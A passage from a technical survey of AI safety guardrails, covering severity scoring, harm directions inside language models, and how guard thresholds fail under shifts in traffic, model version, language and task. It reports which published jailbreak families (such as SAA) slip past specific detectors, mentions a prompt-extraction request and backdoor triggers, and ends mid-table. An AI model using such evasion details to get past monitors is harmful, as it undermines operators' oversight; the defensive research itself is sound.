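FlexGuard also had an advantage because it was trained with rubrics like those behind the FlexBench labels. On public test sets with their own labels, its lead almost disappears. Its average F1 is 84.0 on prompts, against 84.4 for BingoGuard, and 88.3 on responses, against 87.6 for the best rival. FlexGuard is about as good as other recent guard models at telling safe content from unsafe, but its scores better match one particular definition of severity.

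The severity ratings themselves seem to help. When Ding and colleagues trained a model on safe and unsafe labels alone, it averaged 64.3 on FlexBench prompts. Training on the judge's rescaled scores raised the average to 77.9, and reinforcement learning raised it to 81.8. When reinforcement learning rewarded the category but not the score, the average was only 69.7.

### What the scale counts as severe

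The judge's ratings agreed with those of human annotators on 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of responses. Rescaling raised agreement to 72.1% and 65.1%. Ratings from the other two judges that Ding and colleagues tried, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, agreed less often, between about 51% and 56% of the time before rescaling.

The judge was better at ranking messages by severity. The rank correlation between its scores and the human tiers was 0.83 for prompts and 0.81 for responses, where 1 would mean a perfect match in order. So the judge can usually distinguish a mild case from an extreme one, and many of the disagreements are probably between neighbouring tiers. This is a problem because the thresholds separate neighbouring tiers. An operator who moves the threshold from 40 to 60 is relying on the scale to separate moderate from high severity, and FlexGuard can't learn to do that reliably from a judge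 that often confuses the two.

Finer differences in score have even less support. Human annotators sorted messages into five tiers, so their ratings can't show whether a message scored 68 is worse than one scored 62. Reinforcement learning also rewards FlexGuard for matching the judge, so it can learn the judge's consistent mistakes.

A better judge would not remove the problem of comparing different harms. The rubric for responses gives 90 to 100 points to a complete plan for a knife attack, from buying the knife to carrying out each step. It gives 95 to 100 to "What is your prompt?", as an attempt to steal a chatbot's hidden instructions, and to an offer to sell the personal data of 100,000 people. Few people would rank these harms so closely, but content in every category can reach the top of the scale. Its score depends heavily on how explicit and complete it is, which is different from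 how bad the outcome would be. If a message falls into several categories, the rubric scores each one separately and keeps the highest score, so it merges the categories before training begins.

Including outcomes that everyone can picture can make a harm scale more meaningful. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) estimates a scale by comparing harms in pairs. The scale includes eighteen harms from six categories, plus four reference outcomes: an extra ten-minute wait for an online service, the loss of a month's income, a life-threatening injury and the deaths of a hundred people. It can then show whether a threat to expose someone's embarrassing mistake ranks above or below the loss of a month's income, which is more informative than a score of 35. The order still depends on who makes the comparisons, and two operators may disagree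 about it.

### Stricter rules and different rules

FlexBench tests only whether a guard can become more or less strict. Anything blocked at one of its three levels is also blocked at the stricter levels, so one score is enough for all three, at least in principle. It doesn't test what happens when one operator cares more about self-harm and another cares more about cyberattacks.

Platforms can differ in how they treat a single category of content. Ding and colleagues motivate their work with the example of X, which permits consensual adult content if users label it properly, and Reddit, where some communities restrict sexual content. If a platform raised FlexGuard's threshold from 20 to 60 to allow adult content, it would also let through violence and fraud of low and moderate severity.

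FlexGuard names the harm categories along with the score, so a platform could set a higher threshold for sexual content alone. This works well for a message with one kind of harm, although the decision then depends on more than one number. For a message with two kinds, the platform gets both category names but only one score, and can't tell which harm the score refers to.

### Performance in different domains

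A score is also hard to use across categories if the guard model recognises some harms far better than others. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guard models on *POLY-GUARD*, a benchmark of more than 100,000 examples from eight domains, also known as GuardSet-X. To build it, they collected over 150 real policies, including platform rules, professional codes and laws, and extracted more than 1,000 specific rules. Language models then wrote messages that break each rule and harmless messages on the same topics.

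The table shows F1 scores for four of the guard models in five of the areas tested. Granite Guardian is IBM's guard model, and LLM Guard here runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Guard model | Social media messaging | EU AI Act | Finance | Code generation | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 62.1 | 5.3 | 58.5 | 39.0 | 83.5 |
| WildGuard | 76.0 | 56.6 | 86.5 | 55.0 | 80.2 |
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 71.1 | 67.9 | 90.4 | 63.8 | 85.0 |
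| LLM Guard | 76.8 | 50.8 | 85.9 | 49.0 | 83.9 |

No model is best overall. LLM Guard beats Granite Guardian on social media messages but loses to it by 17 points on the EU AI Act. Differences within a domain can be just as large. On rules from Instagram, the 19 models had an average F1 of 0.715 for hate speech but only 0.273 for people misrepresenting their identity.

Newer versions of Llama Guard have not improved evenly across categories. Between the first and fourth versions, average F1 on the Instagram rules rose from 0.294 to 0.605, and F1 on misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692. But F1 on hate speech peaked at 0.777 in the third version and fell to 0.734 in the fourth.

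Kang and colleagues used each guard's own verdicts and did not tune a threshold for each domain. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect a badly placed threshold, and others a mismatch between policies, since Meta didn't write Llama Guard 4's hazard categories with the EU AI Act in mind. The examples are also synthetic. Still, an operator who uses Llama Guard 4 unmodified would catch 75.9% of the harmful cybersecurity messages in this test and 3.8% of those that break the EU AI Act rules. A low risk score is therefore much better evidence that a message is safe on cybersecurity than that it complies with the EU AI Act.

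FlexBench's main results pool all the categories, so they could easily miss differences between them. The benchmark has 282 prompts about discrimination but only 61 about privacy, and just five of its responses concern jailbreaks. A guard could fail on all five and its overall F1 would barely change.

Kang and colleagues also found a difference by severity, though the evidence is narrower. When they altered messages in the EU AI Act domain to slip past the guards, the guards held up better on practices that the Act bans outright than on those it regulates less strictly. The researchers suggest that this is because the worst cases are clearer in meaning. The result is encouraging for operators who worry most about grave harms, but the banned practices also differ from the others in topic, so severity may not be the cause.

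### Whether harm has one direction inside a model

A single harm score would have a natural basis if all harms shared one direction inside a language model. The weights of a linear probe define a direction, and the probe's score is roughly how far the model's internal state lies along it. Researchers compare directions by their cosine, which is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

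The debate began in 2024, when Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in a model's internal state governs whether it refuses a request. Adding this direction to the internal state was enough to make models refuse even harmless requests, as *Minionese* (2026) recounts. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) then found several directions that each influence refusal but barely affect one another, though those found later in the search had weaker effects.

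Refusing a request is also not the same as recognising it as harmful. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined the internal states of three models at the end of the user's message and at the end of the formatting text that follows it. The earlier states grouped prompts mainly by whether they were harmful, and the later states mainly by whether the model refused them. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

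Zhao and colleagues checked that the two directions do different things by asking a model, after harmless requests, whether the request could cause harm. The model was to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. Pushing its internal state along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly", while pushing it along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". A model with only one direction for both couldn't respond in opposite ways. They also found that harmfulness directions vary more between risk categories than refusal directions do.

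Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared eleven types of refusal and related behaviour, including refusals of crime requests, of questions with missing information and of tasks that the model can't do. The cosines between their directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Yet pushing a model along any of them had much the same effect. In Google's Gemma 2, at the chosen strength, every direction made the model refuse at least 92% of the prompts that called for refusal and at least 93% of the harmless ones. The directions differed in the style of refusal they produced, which might cite the law, claim confusion or point out that the model has no body. Joad and colleagues attribute this to a core of internal features shared by all the types, plus a long tail of specialised ones. Many directions can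 therefore act as a single control over how often a model refuses, but that control didn't help Gemma tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

The best evidence for a single direction of harm comes from Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*. They trained a separate linear probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, such as racial hate, employment scams and weapons, and measured how many dimensions the 55 directions need. With σ₁, σ₂ and so on as the strengths of the successive dimensions, from strongest to weakest, the effective rank is the smallest m for which

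(σ₁² + … + σₘ²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ 0.95

In Llama 3.1 8B, the answer was 1 in every layer but one. A single dimension accounted for at least 95% of the total.

Even when the effective rank is 1, the remaining 5% can matter. For example, the directions (10, 1) and (10, −1) differ only in their second coordinate, yet the first accounts for 200 of their total squared length of 202, or 99%. A guardrail that keeps only the dominant dimension may be able to detect harm but not identify which kind it is.

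Shah and colleagues also found signs of further structure. When they removed each probe's direction from the internal states and trained new probes on what was left, the new probes were still highly accurate. The new directions also lay close to a single line, though less closely than the original ones.

The dominant dimension may also partly reflect how the probes were trained. Each probe learned from only ten harmful prompts and ten ordinary ones, and the ordinary prompts always came from the same general-purpose dataset. The 55 directions may therefore partly capture other differences between the two datasets, such as their style. The probes were also much less accurate on new data. The strongest trigger words for both weapons and data theft included "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman", which supports this suspicion.

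Several studies from 2026 also find a strong component common to different kinds of harm. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) fits one harm direction per layer and compares it with the model's internal state as it processes each prompt. In a Llama model, the cosine between the two starts near zero for all prompts. It then climbs steadily for harmful prompts, to about 0.4 or more in the late layers, but not for harmless ones. The same pattern appeared in four model families and for diverse kinds of harm. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) studies how models write harmful text rather than how they recognise it. It finds that the weights that matter for writing about malware overlap substantially with those for physical harm, but hardly at all with those for answering trivia questions.

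*The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) separated a general harm direction from the part specific to each of eleven categories, then tested whether the specific part still made prompts seem more harmful to the model. The effect was clear for hate, harassment and violence, and for adult content; smaller for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy; and weak or absent for the rest. The categories ranked in nearly the same order in three models, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.97, so the pattern is unlikely to be noise. A probe that uses only the general direction would miss part of the signal for some harms and almost none of it for others.

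*HarmThoughts* (2026) finds distinct directions for different kinds of harmful behaviour in the reasoning that models write before they answer. Even a single kind of harmful behaviour may not have a fixed direction. According to *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026), a direction for self-harm taken from an early layer doesn't work in late layers.

The evidence is consistent with harms sharing a large common component, and some also having components of their own. The common component is useful for deciding whether a message is harmful at all. Zhao and colleagues used their harmfulness direction to build a guard that gives each message a single score. It correctly classified as harmless 78.5% to 100% of the harmless requests that their three models had wrongly refused, compared with 50% to 84.4% for Llama Guard 3. An operator who wants to treat self-harm differently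 from cyberattacks would also need the specific components.

Even a perfect common direction for harm might not measure severity. Researchers usually find harm directions by contrasting harmful prompts with harmless ones. Like training on "safe" and "unsafe" labels, this method doesn't ensure that a nerve-agent recipe scores higher than an insult.

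## Thresholds that stop working when ordinary traffic changes

An operator who sets a threshold from a sample of harmless messages assumes that later messages will resemble the sample. Next month's traffic or questions from users in another country may differ from it. If the new harmless messages tend to score higher, the guardrail blocks more of them than the operator intended, even though nobody has attacked it or changed the guard model.

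A distribution shift occurs when the messages in use differ from those the operator tuned on. It often causes threshold shift, where harmful messages still score higher than harmless ones but the threshold is in the wrong place. The operator can fix this by moving the threshold. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) points out that this can't fix ranking collapse, where the scores no longer put harmful messages above harmless ones.

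### When harm becomes more common

Suppose a guard model gives well-calibrated probabilities for traffic in which 20% of messages are harmful, and the share then rises to 35%. Its probabilities are now too low. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a message x is harmful are

p/(1 − p) = [P(x|harmful) / P(x|harmless)] × [π/(1 − π)]

where π is the share of harmful messages. If the messages within each class stay the same, so does the first factor, the likelihood ratio. Only the second factor changes. With π′ as the new share and p′ as the corrected probability, taking logarithms gives

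log[p′/(1 − p′)] = log[p/(1 − p)] + log[π′/(1 − π′)] − log[π/(1 − π)]

The correction multiplies every message's odds of being harmful by the same factor. When the share of harmful messages rises from 20% to 35%, the odds of harm before reading a message rise from 0.25 to 0.54, a factor of 2.15. A score of 0.50 means odds of 1, which become 2.15, so the corrected score is 2.15/3.15 = 0.68. Similarly, 0.10 becomes 0.19 and 0.90 becomes 0.95. An operator who wants to block every message that is more likely harmful than not can correct all the scores or, equivalently, lower the threshold on the uncorrected scores from 0.50 to 0.32.

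The correction keeps messages in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change. TPR and FPR at a fixed threshold don't change either, because each depends on only one class of message. An operator with a fixed FPR limit therefore doesn't need the correction. It matters to operators who set the threshold by weighing how bad a wrong block is against how bad a missed harm is, because the best threshold then depends on how many messages of each kind arrive.

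A change in the share of harmful messages matters most when a guard model moves from a benchmark to ordinary traffic. If the model's probabilities are right for a test set that is half harmful, but only one message in 1,000 is harmful in use, a score of 0.95 should be corrected to about 0.02.

The operator also has to know the new share. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trace the adjustment of a classifier's outputs to Saerens and colleagues, and a method that detects and corrects such shifts from a classifier's predictions to Lipton and colleagues. With two classes, the share of flagged messages q is enough for an estimate, because q = TPR × π′ + FPR × (1 − π′), and therefore

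π′ = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If TPR is 80%, FPR is 5% and the guardrail now flags 31.25% of messages, the new share of harmful messages is (0.3125 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) = 35%. When harm is rare, a small change in FPR can badly distort this estimate. Suppose TPR is 90%, FPR is 1% and one message in 1,000 is harmful. If FPR rose to 2% but the calculation still used 1%, the estimated harmful share would be 1.2%, about twelve times the true value.

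Correcting a threshold for the share of harmful messages assumes that the mix of messages within each class stays the same. A wave of investment scams changes the harmful class on a service where most harmful messages used to be harassment. The harmless class can change too, for example when a school term starts and pupils bring chemistry homework about explosives. Both changes alter the likelihood ratios, and adjusting for the share of harm can't account for that.

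Changes in the share of harmful messages seem to be only part of the problem. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) examines harmfulness scores taken from a chatbot's internal states. When the original data and a new test set were adjusted to have the same share of harmful messages, the threshold carried over from the original data gave one score an F1 of 0.790 on the new set, compared with 0.796 for the best possible threshold. The gaps were larger for two other kinds of score.

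### From curated prompts to real users

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested what happens when harmless messages change in character. They used four detectors that read a chatbot's internal signals as it processes a prompt:

- *MTK* compares the prompt, layer by layer, with a bank of 1,600 reference prompts, half of them harmless and half malicious. It flags prompts whose pattern of nearest neighbours is unusual.
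- *GradSafe* uses gradients, which describe how a change in the model's weights would affect its output, and compares the prompt's gradients with those of known safe and unsafe prompts.
- *HiddenDetect* looks for signs of refusal in the internal states.
- A *linear probe* gets its weights from MTK's 1,600 reference prompts.

For comparison, they added a method that reads only the text and measures its perplexity, or how badly a language model predicts the wording. They ran all five methods with Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna, four chatbots of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

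They set each threshold to give an FPR of 5% on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On other Dolly prompts, MTK's FPR stayed close to 5%. They then applied the same thresholds to harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of messages that real users sent to a chatbot.

| FPR on real-user prompts (target 5%) | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
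| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

MTK flagged between 2.3 and 5.4 times as many harmless prompts as intended. Each threshold was based on only 200 prompts, so chance alone could plausibly push the rate to about 9%, but sixteen of the twenty results were above that. On WildChat, a second collection of real conversations, the rate was above 5% in nineteen of the twenty cases. Removing the prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference.

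The gap arises because Dolly prompts get lower scores than real users' prompts, so a threshold calibrated on them is too low. MTK and the linear probe also had Dolly prompts in their harmless reference data, so the calibration prompts resembled examples that the detectors already treated as harmless. Sample size doesn't explain the gap, because MTK's FPR was lower when Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated it on equally small samples from ToxicChat instead of Dolly.

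Setting the thresholds on real-user prompts brought the FPR back to about 5%, but the detectors then missed many more attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues measured detection on twelve attack families: SAA, Zulu, AutoDAN, nanoGCG, DrAttack, IJP, JailJudge, PAIR, TAP and three variants of PAP. With Llama 2, MTK's average TPR across the families fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. With Mistral, GradSafe's fell from 75.4% to 35.0%. Much of the detection under the curated thresholds had depended on a higher FPR than the operator had chosen.

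### Why AUROC hides the missed attacks

Results varied widely around the 57.0% average. On Llama 2, MTK caught 93.6% of AutoDAN prompts but only 11.4% of SAA prompts, although its AUROC was high for both (0.969 and 0.942). On Llama 3, it caught 0.2% of SAA prompts, despite an AUROC of 0.918.

AUROC can be high while detection is poor because it is the average TPR over every FPR from 0 to 100%. An operator who limits the FPR to 5% can use only the first twentieth of that range. A detector with a TPR of 0% up to that limit and 100% above it would still have an AUROC of 0.95.

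The SAA result on Llama 2 is close to this extreme. If all SAA prompts had the same score and 5.8% of harmless prompts scored higher, AUROC would be 0.942, as it was in the study, and TPR would jump from zero to 100% at an FPR of 5.8%. In the study, TPR rose from 11.4% to 100% as FPR went from 5.4% to 7.6%. If the scores of SAA and harmless prompts had instead followed two bell curves of equal width, the same AUROC would have meant a TPR of about 72% at an FPR of 5%.

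A threshold with an FPR of 7.6% would have caught the whole family, but it would also have raised 22,000 more false alarms per million harmless messages. To choose that threshold, the operator would need to know where the family's scores lie, and scores lie elsewhere for other families and other chatbots. Because so many scores are bunched together, a slightly different calibration sample could also move the threshold from one side of the bunch to the other. Tehabsim and colleagues regard the Llama 2 miss as sensitive to this sampling error and the Llama 3 miss as stable.

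All the published SAA prompts share the same request, so a further test used 850 SAA prompts with different requests to check whether that request caused the misses. MTK caught 11.2% of them on Llama 2, 0.7% on Llama 3 and 1.8% on Vicuna. With part of the attack text removed from the same prompts, it caught 93.5% and 96.9% on the two Llama models, but only 6.7% on Vicuna. On the Llama models, then, MTK could detect the harmful requests but missed them when the full attack text was present.

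At the 5% target, eleven of the sixteen pairings of an internal detector with a chatbot had at least one family of 50 or more prompts with an AUROC of 0.85 or higher but a TPR below 20%. Excluding SAA reduced the count to nine pairings.

The problem is worse at a limit of 1%, where no internal detector had an average TPR above 41.6%. The results for Llama 3 show that AUROC is a poor guide to performance in this range.

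| Detector (with Llama 3) | Average AUROC | TPR at 5% target | TPR at 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Perplexity | 0.595 | 23.3% | 16.0% |

MTK has the best AUROC, but at the stricter limit the linear probe catches more than twice as many attacks. Perplexity ranks prompts little better than chance overall, yet it nearly matches MTK at a 1% FPR because it catches almost all attacks in some families, including every SAA prompt, and very few in others. Tehabsim and colleagues warn against reading their results as a ranking of detectors, since they had to adapt some detectors to new chatbots. They recommend reporting the TPR for each attack family at a stated FPR, along with the FPR on realistic traffic.

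### How reference prompts move the score

Recalibration changes only the threshold. With a detector like MTK, an operator can also change the scores by choosing different reference prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious references with SAA-like prompts that were not in the test set. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary malicious prompts. Each time, they reset the threshold for an FPR of 5% and averaged the results over three reference banks.

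| Chatbot | SAA: original bank | SAA: SAA-like replacements | Other eleven: original bank | Other eleven: ordinary replacements | Other eleven: SAA-like replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 100% | 56.3% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

With the new references, detection of SAA on Llama 3 and Vicuna rose from almost none to complete, but average TPR on the other eleven families fell by about six or seven points. On Mistral, detection got worse for SAA and collapsed for the other families. On Llama 2, detection of the other families fell about as much in the control, which used ordinary replacements, so the SAA-like prompts don't seem responsible for that loss.

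The trade-off probably arises because all the families share one threshold. New references change the scores of both harmless prompts and attacks, so a threshold that keeps false alarms at 5% may then be higher than the scores of attacks that the detector used to catch.

Even random changes to the reference bank can greatly affect detection. When Tehabsim and colleagues kept the test prompts fixed and drew a new bank, detection of SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. Average AUROC stayed fairly stable in runs that also varied the other random choices. Among about fifty runs, the random settings in MTK's published code gave the best average AUROC on three chatbots and the second best on the fourth, so an operator should probably expect worse performance from a fresh bank than the published results show. Tehabsim and colleagues caution that the differences between banks were not consistently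 larger than the uncertainty from the limited number of test prompts.

The chatbots in this study are small and date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact rates may not hold for current systems. The attacks were all published, and nobody adapted them to the detectors, so the results probably overstate how well the detectors would catch a real attack. But a missed attack prompt doesn't always lead to a harmful reply. When the researchers read 40 replies that an automatic judge had marked as harmful, only three contained harm that someone could act on. Some families have as few as 19 prompts.

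### When the chatbot changes instead

An update to a chatbot changes its internal state, so a detector that reads that state can stop meeting its target FPR even if the traffic stays the same. Shire and Kim trained linear probes on one version of a language model, set the threshold for an FPR of 1%, and then scored the same prompts with another version. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell by only 0.0058.

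Small shifts in the scores have large effects because the threshold sits far out in the tail of the harmless prompts' scores. If those scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that 1% of harmless prompts reach is 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If every prompt's score rises by one standard deviation, the threshold is only 1.33 above the new average, and about 9% of harmless prompts reach it. AUROC stays the same because the harmful prompts' scores have risen by the same amount.

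Changes in the average and the spread explain most of what Shire and Kim saw. In about 90% of the 63 comparisons for which they had registered predictions in advance, these changes accounted for the change in the false positive rate to within a factor of 1.5.

The error can go in either direction. When one version of Mistral replaced another, the false positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its old value, and the true positive rate dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%. An operator tracking only complaints about false alarms would have seen an improvement.

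It is less clear how often this would happen in practice. The FPR at least doubled in eight of the first nine comparisons, but most of these replaced a raw language model with a version trained to follow instructions, a change that a live chatbot rarely undergoes. The other nine comparisons involved later training steps and new releases. The FPR at least doubled in two of them and at least halved in one.

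An operator who has kept a set of harmless prompts can repair the threshold with little effort. Scoring 1,000 of them with the new version and setting a new threshold from those scores brought the average FPR to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The TPR at that FPR depended on the updated model and ranged from 35.1% to 72.1%.

Operators can also set the new threshold without the stored prompts, by choosing it so that the guardrail flags the same share of all live messages as before. This works only if the share of harmful messages hasn't changed. In a test where that share rose from 1% to 5%, harmful messages made up most of the flagged messages, which pushed the threshold too high. The FPR fell to between 12% and 31% of its target, and the TPR fell to between 20.5% and 32.0%.

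### Languages and dialects

A service that opens in a new country often screens messages in the new language with a threshold chosen for English. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, isolated the effect of language on guards that check each action an AI agent is about to take, such as a bank transfer. Their test has 1,220 proposed actions, each with the user's request, the history and a correct verdict. They translated only the request, into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic, so any systematic change in a guard's results could come only from the language.

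FPR or TPR changed significantly in 39 of 77 combinations of guard and language. Open models with 12 to 30 billion parameters tended to block more harmless steps. The FPR of Nemotron 3.5 30B, for example, rose by 4.7 percentage points in German and 5.0 in Amharic. TPR fell significantly only in guards with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the largest drop was 7.4 points, for Nemotron Nano 9B in Amharic. Rewording the request in English had a smaller effect.

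The averages can also hide severe failures on single requests. With one request in Turkish, a guard called TS-Guard blocked 92% of steps, up from 12%.

Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, two of the strongest models in the test, showed no significant change in any language. But Gemini gave the same verdicts when the researchers withheld the request, so its result isn't evidence that it understood the translations.

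Only some of these changes look like threshold shift. Moving a threshold always moves recall (TPR) and FPR in the same direction, if it moves them at all. Nemotron Nano's results in Amharic fit this pattern, because its FPR fell by 1.4 points as its recall fell. In German, however, TS-Guard's FPR rose by 3.6 points while its recall fell by 2.6. If that fall in recall is more than noise, the ranking itself got worse, and a new threshold would not fully repair it.

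Guardrails can misclassify local expressions even in a form of English. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 guardrails on RabakBench, a set of 1,341 messages in Singlish, an English-based creole from Singapore, with translations into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. For guardrails that returned a probability, it used a threshold of 0.5, as many operators would. Most of the guardrails marked "jump down MRT track" as serious self-harm. People in Singapore commonly use the phrase, which refers to the country's metro, to express frustration.

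| Guardrail | F1 in Singlish | F1 in Chinese | F1 in Malay | F1 in Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60.5 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 73.8 |
| WildGuard | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 66.5 | 0.6 | 18.5 | 0.6 |

WildGuard and Amazon's service catch almost nothing in Tamil, while Llama Guard 4 does better in Tamil than in Singlish. The F1 scores mostly measure recall, because 76.6% of the messages are unsafe. A guardrail that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 87, which is higher than any tested guardrail's average. The test is also harder than ordinary traffic, since about a fifth of the Singlish messages came from a search for examples that fool existing guardrails. Chua and colleagues didn't vary the threshold, so their results can't show how much of the loss a better threshold would recover.

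Evidence from outside guardrails suggests that the right threshold can differ greatly between languages. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) studies models that handle a request only if their confidence is high enough. The threshold that kept errors within 5% was 0.52 in English but ranged from 0.44 to 0.94 across the languages in one part of the study. A single threshold would be too lax for some languages and needlessly strict for others.

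One possible cause is that a language adds a roughly constant amount to every score. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a multilingual guard model, describes a shortcut in which non-Latin script alone raises the unsafe score, and designs its training data to remove it. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) tries a simpler remedy on reward models, which rate the quality of a chatbot's replies. It estimates the offset for each language and subtracts it. This can't make the models treat languages equally if scores are also more spread out in some languages than in others. For the same reason, a separate guardrail threshold for each language can equalise the FPR, but the TPR may still differ.

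English isn't always the safest language for chatbots. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested 61 configurations of commercial chatbots on harmful prompts in ten languages, and 22 were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data. This result concerns the chatbots' own refusals, so it doesn't contradict the results for separate guard models. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, found the highest guard-model scores in English in every model family and warns that English tests overstate how well these models work.

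Dialects are harder to handle, because an operator may not know which one a user is writing in. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models were on average 4% less accurate for texts in African American Language than for the same content in mainstream English. On guardrails themselves, *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites earlier work in which systems for detecting harmful content disproportionately flagged text that resembled African American English. An overall FPR can hide this disparity. If 5% of harmless messages are in a dialect with an FPR of 4.8% and the rest have an FPR of 0.8%, the overall rate is exactly 1%, but speakers of the dialect get six times as many wrongful refusals per message.

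### New tasks and formats

A change in what users ask for can have the same effect as a change of language. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested AI agent guardrails that work by comparing texts for similarity. The threshold was set so that it produced no false alarms on 192 harmless replies from either of two models. The guardrail then wrongly flagged 15 of 192 replies from one model (7.8%) and 69 of 192 from the other (35.9%) when it was tested on new kinds of legitimate request with source documents in new formats. Raising the threshold to avoid false alarms had also cut the real problems it caught for the first model from 11 of 19 to 1.

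In other cases the signal still works when the task changes, and only the threshold fails. *SpecGuard* (2026) detects backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. It measures agreement between models, which drops when a trigger is present. Without a trigger, agreement averages about 0.83 on school maths problems and 0.68 on news summaries, because there are more reasonable ways to write a summary. A threshold that suits the maths problems could therefore flag many ordinary summaries. Yet on every task, average agreement falls far below its normal range when a trigger is present, and even on summaries AUROC is 0.874.

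The size of the error depends on the new material. In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026), 10% of ordinary text exceeded the threshold of a probe for memorised text. The rate was 3.8% on answers full of numbers and 12.7% on instructions to a chatbot. An operator could correct either rate with a sample of the new material, but a feature that has just launched has no such sample. The operator can only guess its false-positive rate until enough harmless messages arrive and someone checks them.

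## When harmful messages no longer score above harmless ones

Under ranking collapse, the guardrail can catch more harmful messages only by flagging roughly the same share of harmless ones.

### Why rescaling can't repair a ranking

Suppose a guard model relies too heavily on alarming words and gives six new messages these scores.

| Message | Truth | Score | Score squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks how to build a pipe bomb | harmful | 0.90 | 0.81 |
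| Asks how to shoot a portrait in low light | harmless | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Wants to blow up a holiday photo to poster size | harmless | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Wants to slip sleeping tablets into a date's drink | harmful | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Wants a warm letter asking a widow to fund a fake charity | harmful | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Asks for a soup recipe | harmless | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The harmful message scores higher in five of the nine pairs, so AUROC is 0.56. Squaring the scores makes them all smaller but keeps them in the same order, so AUROC stays at 0.56. A threshold of 0.50 on the original scores flags the first four messages, as does a threshold of 0.25 on the squared scores.

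The same is true of any strictly increasing function g, because s ≥ t exactly when g(s) ≥ g(t). Every threshold on the rescaled scores flags the same messages as some threshold on the original ones, so rescaling creates no new operating points. The usual calibration methods rescale scores in this way, as does the correction for a changed share of harmful messages. They can make a score of 0.90 mean a 90% chance of harm, but they can't move the message about the drink above the one about the portrait. The operator still has to flag two of the three harmless messages to catch the message about the drink.

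Applying a decreasing function to the score reverses the order of the messages, so an AUROC of 0.10 would become 0.90. A score that consistently ranks harmless messages above harmful ones is therefore still useful, and the worst case is an AUROC near 0.5.

An adjustment can also change the order of messages if it uses something besides the score, such as the message's language. Suppose harmless English messages score 0.1 and 0.2 and harmful ones 0.3 and 0.4, while harmless French messages score 0.6 and 0.7 and harmful ones 0.8 and 0.9. The ranking is perfect within each language, but the AUROC for all eight messages together is only 0.75. A separate threshold for each language completely fixes what looks like a partial ranking collapse.

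### Probes moved between benchmarks

The clearest case of ranking collapse comes from vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The image can affect whether a request is safe. For example, asking how to serve a dish is harmless if the photo shows fresh food, but not if it shows spoiled food.

*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* tests linear probes on two open models, Qwen3-VL-8B and SmolVLM2-2.2B. The researchers trained each probe on one of two public benchmarks, VSCBench or MSSBench, and set its threshold to give a false positive rate of 5% on that benchmark. They then applied the probe, with the same threshold, to the other benchmark. They ran sixteen tests, covering two models, four depths inside each model and both directions of transfer.

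| Probe and threshold | FPR | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Old threshold, MSSBench to VSCBench | 55% to 79.5% | 60.0% to 91.1% |
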